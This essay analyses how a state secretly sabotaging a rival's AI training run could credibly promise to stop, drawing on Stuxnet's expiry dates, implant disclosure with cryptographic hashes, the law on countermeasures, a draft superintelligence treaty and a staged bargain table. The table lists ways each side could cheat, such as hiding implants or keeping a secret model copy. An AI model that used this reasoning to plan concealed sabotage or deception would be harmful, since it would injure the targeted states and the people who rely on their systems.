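An expiry date in a cyberweapon's code can look like a promise to stop the sabotage, but Stuxnet's best-known date, 24 June 2012, only limited the worm's spread and offered no relief to a plant it had already reached. In Defense One's *Stuxnet's kill switch seen as unusual feature* (2012), Liam O Murchu of the security company Symantec explains that the code would still run after that day, but would check the computer's clock and no longer copy itself to USB sticks.

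An earlier version of Stuxnet shows how easily a saboteur can replace an expiring weapon. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, describes code that could close valves at Natanz and would stop infecting new computers on 4 July 2009. Its successor, which changed the speed of the centrifuges, dates from 22 June 2009, and the attackers released it the next day, according to Securelist's *The Day The Stuxnet Died*. If Iran had found the first version and waited for it to expire, the second would have arrived 11 days before the deadline. Securelist's analysts thought the attackers also planned to have retired or replaced the later version by its 2012 expiry date.

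Expiry dates are more useful when a saboteur can't reach its own malware. Stuxnet 0.5 had to work on networks without an internet connection, so its makers gave it only limited remote control. A government that ordered it to stop might not have reached every copy in time. Conventional forces have had the same problem. In 1940 a German commander tried to call off the bombing of Rotterdam as the city surrendered, but his order reached the air base late and the bombers dropped 60 tons of explosives.

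A better design would make stopping the default. The malware could shut down unless its owner renewed it every 30 days, much as Pauly suggests giving sanctions a time limit. SecurityWeek reports that Duqu, spyware related to Stuxnet, had a lifespan of 30 days. A sincere saboteur would give up very little by accepting such a limit. But the target would have to find and analyse the code before the limit could reassure it, and it still couldn't tell whether a replacement was coming.

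### Giving up the way back in

The most convincing step is to give up any remaining access, because a state that planned to resume the sabotage would need it. The saboteur can do this by quietly removing its implants or by telling the target about the weaknesses in the target's systems.

Quietly removing an implant proves little, because the target can't tell a removed implant from a better hidden one. Removal can also destroy evidence. SecurityWeek reports that after Flame, a spying program found in Iran, was discovered, its controllers ordered it to erase all traces of itself. Disclosing the sabotage is much stronger evidence because the target can check each item disclosed.

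Disclosing flaws and implants to the target also harms the saboteur. Once the target repairs a flaw, other users of the same equipment may repair it too, and the saboteur loses access to their systems as well. The design of an implant may help investigators trace past attacks to the same author. Few governments would hand over the names of recruited insiders, who could face prison or execution. At most, they could stop contacting these people or help them leave.

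A saboteur can disclose a software flaw with less embarrassment by reporting it to the manufacturer. The *Washington Post* reported that the US National Security Agency did this in 2017 after losing control of a hacking tool that exploited a flaw in Windows. Microsoft released a patch in March, two months before the WannaCry hackers used the same flaw. But the target of an AI sabotage campaign would learn less from such a report, because it might not know that the patch was connected to its bargain with the saboteur.

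The target's biggest worry is that the list is incomplete. The target can estimate how much is missing with a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose its investigators find five implants before they see the saboteur's list, which has 12 entries and includes four of those five. If the list covers four-fifths of what the investigators found, it may cover four-fifths of everything, which implies 15 implants in total. Twelve are on the list and the investigators found one more, so about two remain unknown.

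This estimate is probably too low. It assumes the implants investigators can find are typical of the rest, but a dishonest saboteur would leave out the ones hardest to find. The number of implants also matters less than what they can do, since one hidden route into the cooling system could be enough.

A saboteur that won't disclose all its implants at once can still protect itself against false suspicion. On the day of the bargain, it lists every implant and gives the target a cryptographic hash of each entry, a short code that matches only that exact text and doesn't reveal it. If the target later finds an implant, the saboteur can reveal the matching entry to prove that the implant was on the list. This would show that the implant wasn't planted after the bargain, but not that nobody had used it since.

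Giving up access also weakens the threat that made the target comply. Suppose the target values its project at 40 and expects punishment for defiance to do 100 in harm. It sees an 80% chance of punishment if it defies and a 60% chance if it complies, and punishment despite compliance could still do 80% of that harm by hitting permitted work. Its expected harm is then 80 if it defies and 48 if it complies. Complying avoids only 32 in expected harm, which is less than the project is worth, so the target defies. If disclosure halves the harm that could still fall on permitted work, the expected harm from complying falls to 24. Complying now avoids 56, so the target complies. But if the disclosure also cuts the chance of punishment for defiance to 60%, complying avoids only 36 and the target defies again. The saboteur should therefore first give up access that threatens only permitted work.

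### What the law says about stopping

International law already requires some sabotage to end when the other side complies. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state may take in response to another state's breach of international law. Dias (2024), in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, explains that its purpose must be to make the other state stop or repair the breach, not to punish it. A countermeasure must be proportionate, temporary and free of military force. If several measures would work and one is reversible, the state must choose that one. Encrypting a rival's training data and later handing over the key would fit this rule better than corrupting the data.

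Under the text on state responsibility that the United Nations' International Law Commission completed in 2001, an injured state must call on the other state to meet its obligations before taking countermeasures. It must also give notice of its decision to take them and offer to negotiate, though it may act urgently to preserve its rights. Once the other state has complied, the countermeasures must end "forthwith", in the words of the commentary.

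States disagree about what a state must do before a cyber operation, because a warning may let the other side block it. The UK government holds that a state need not always give prior notice, for example when it responds to a covert intrusion. Dias counts the United States, Switzerland, Italy and Costa Rica among the states that would also waive the prior demand in urgent cases. She disagrees with them about waiving the demand, which she considers easy to satisfy because even a general condemnation of the breach may be enough. But she would waive notice if giving it would defeat the measure's purpose and a peaceful settlement remained possible.

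For a target that wants assurance, a demand matters more than advance warning of sabotage. The target learns from the demand what to change and which government cares, while a warning would mainly help it defend itself. A state that publicly condemned an AI project and then sabotaged it without warning would still have identified the conduct it wanted to end.

The duty to end a countermeasure once the target complies is not in dispute, so a government could publicly affirm it without saying whether it has taken any countermeasures. This is easy to do and gives the government's own lawyers a standard to cite. But compliance can include compensation and guarantees against repetition, so a saboteur could always claim that something was still missing, and no court can review an operation that nobody admits. The rule also applies only if the target broke international law, and no treaty yet forbids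 a state to build superintelligence, so most sabotage under MAIM would not qualify as a countermeasure.

### What proposed AI agreements would require

A treaty could create the missing legal obligation, and one detailed draft also sets terms for sabotage. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a ban on large training runs. If a state tries to build superintelligence anyway, others may take "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, as a last resort.

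The acting state would have to publish a statement that identifies its targets, sets the conditions for stopping and commits it to stopping once they are met. It would have to end the action once the coalition certified that the dangerous activity had stopped, once the target verifiably gave up the chips or other assets involved, or once the acting state decided that the threat was over. Such a commitment is much closer to a coercive assurance than anything in the MAIM proposal.

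However, the draft works by having governments acknowledge their actions instead of denying them. They must do so at the start of an action or "as soon as security permits", a phrase a government could use to delay for years. An executive council would review each action, but its first members would be the United States and China, also the most likely saboteurs. The draft also asks the parties not to retaliate against an action that meets the rules, so the target would depend heavily on that review.

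The draft's procedure for requesting explanations could also support a promise that nobody admits making. A state that suspects a breach, including misuse of Protective Actions, could ask another state for an explanation. That state would have to acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer within five days. Scher and colleagues modelled this on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days. Governments could use a similar channel to investigate failures at data centres. The United States and Russia agreed in 2013 to use their nuclear hotline centres for questions about cyber incidents.

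A reply through such a channel is very useful if it confirms that an old implant caused the failure and explains how to remove it, but a bare denial is of little use. Full records of a breakdown could help an attacker, so the target should send only the time and type of failure and keep the records for its own engineers or a neutral laboratory.

The draft's other useful part protects whistleblowers. The domestic oversight that Spaniel and Poznansky describe may never alert a foreign target, but under the draft, insiders could report violations to another member state and receive asylum for themselves and their families. The draft's examples concern hidden chips and forbidden research, but its wording covers any violation, so it seems to include sabotage of a project that had complied. Few intelligence services would welcome these protections, so accepting them would be good evidence of sincerity.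 They would still not expose an operation so small that everyone involved was loyal.

The draft would still leave spying and sabotage hard to tell apart. Each party would promise not to interfere when the others lawfully collect intelligence to check compliance. A target that found a foreign listening tool might therefore have to leave it in place without knowing what else the tool could do.

Other proposals contain less on this question. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* lists communication and verification between rivals, effective sabotage techniques and remote data centres among MAIM's requirements. Rivals could use that communication to promise to stop, but the list does not include such a promise. In May 2025, Barnett and Scher treated credible non-aggression as an open question. The draft treaty they helped write six months later resolves it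 only for sabotage that a state eventually admits.

### From first contact to the end of a quiet period

Governments without a treaty could combine several of these devices and exchange them in stages, so that neither side loses everything if the other cheats. Relief has to follow compliance promptly. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* cites research on armed groups linked to people indicted by the International Criminal Court. The groups' attacks on civilians fell after the indictments but returned to the old level when the court did not lift the indictments.

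Suppose country A has been secretly sabotaging a large training run in country B, and both trust a third country enough to use it as an intermediary. The table lists the steps of a possible bargain.

| Day | What happens | How A could cheat | How B could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A sends word that interference will end if the run stops | Use an envoy with no authority | Leak the message |
| 15 | A predicts a harmless change on one of B's computers | Show one team's work and hide another's | Use the clue to hunt for other implants |
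| 30 | Both sign a general pledge. A hands over hashes of 12 implants and reveals three | Leave the best implants off the list | Take the information and keep training |
| 31 | B stops the run, leaves an encrypted copy of the unfinished model with the intermediary and deletes its own | Add a new demand | Keep a secret copy |
| 31–40 | A grace period lets A's order reach isolated machines | Attack and call it a late order | Move chips to a hidden site |
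| 40–100 | First 60 quiet days | Attack in ways that look like accidents | Continue the research on a small scale |
| 100 | A reveals five more implants, and the intermediary checks B's chips | Reveal only implants that no longer work | Show inspectors the wrong machines |
| 100–160 | Second 60 quiet days | Recruit new insiders | Blame A for an ordinary failure |
| 160 | A reveals the last four, and the intermediary checks again | Replace them with new ones | Restart in another country |
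| 160–220 | Last 60 quiet days | Wait for day 221 | Wait for day 221 |

B initially sees a 50% chance that the sabotage will continue. It thinks a sincere A would be twice as likely as an insincere one to make the prediction and reveal the first three implants. When A does both, B lowers its estimate to 33%, which is low enough for B to stop the run.

Suppose an insincere A would strike about once every 90 days, and accidents of the same kind are equally common. By day 75, after 35 quiet days, B's doubt is down to 25%. Then a permitted training job produces corrupted results. The failure doubles the odds that A is still active, and B's doubt rises to just over 40%, where it would restart the project.

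B asks about the failure through the intermediary, and A denies involvement, which barely changes B's mind. B's engineers then repeat the work on other machines, trace the error to one worn-out chip and rule out tampering, which brings B's doubt back to 25%. A 180-day bargain has an 86% chance of at least one such accident. Without a way to investigate, B might well restart its project because of a broken chip.

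If B finds no sign of sabotage by day 220, its doubt has fallen to about 6%, assuming that an insincere A would attack within six months. If half of B's doubt on day 31 was that A was insincere but patient enough to wait, the quiet period alone lowers the doubt only to 22%. If B again thinks a sincere A would be twice as likely as an insincere one to make the disclosures on days 100 and 160, they reduce its doubt further, to about 12%.

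The intermediary could give A a reason to keep its pledge after day 220 by holding the unfinished model until the pledge expires and returning it to B if A attacks again. The model would lose value as AI methods improved, so B would need another way to respond to a breach several years later.
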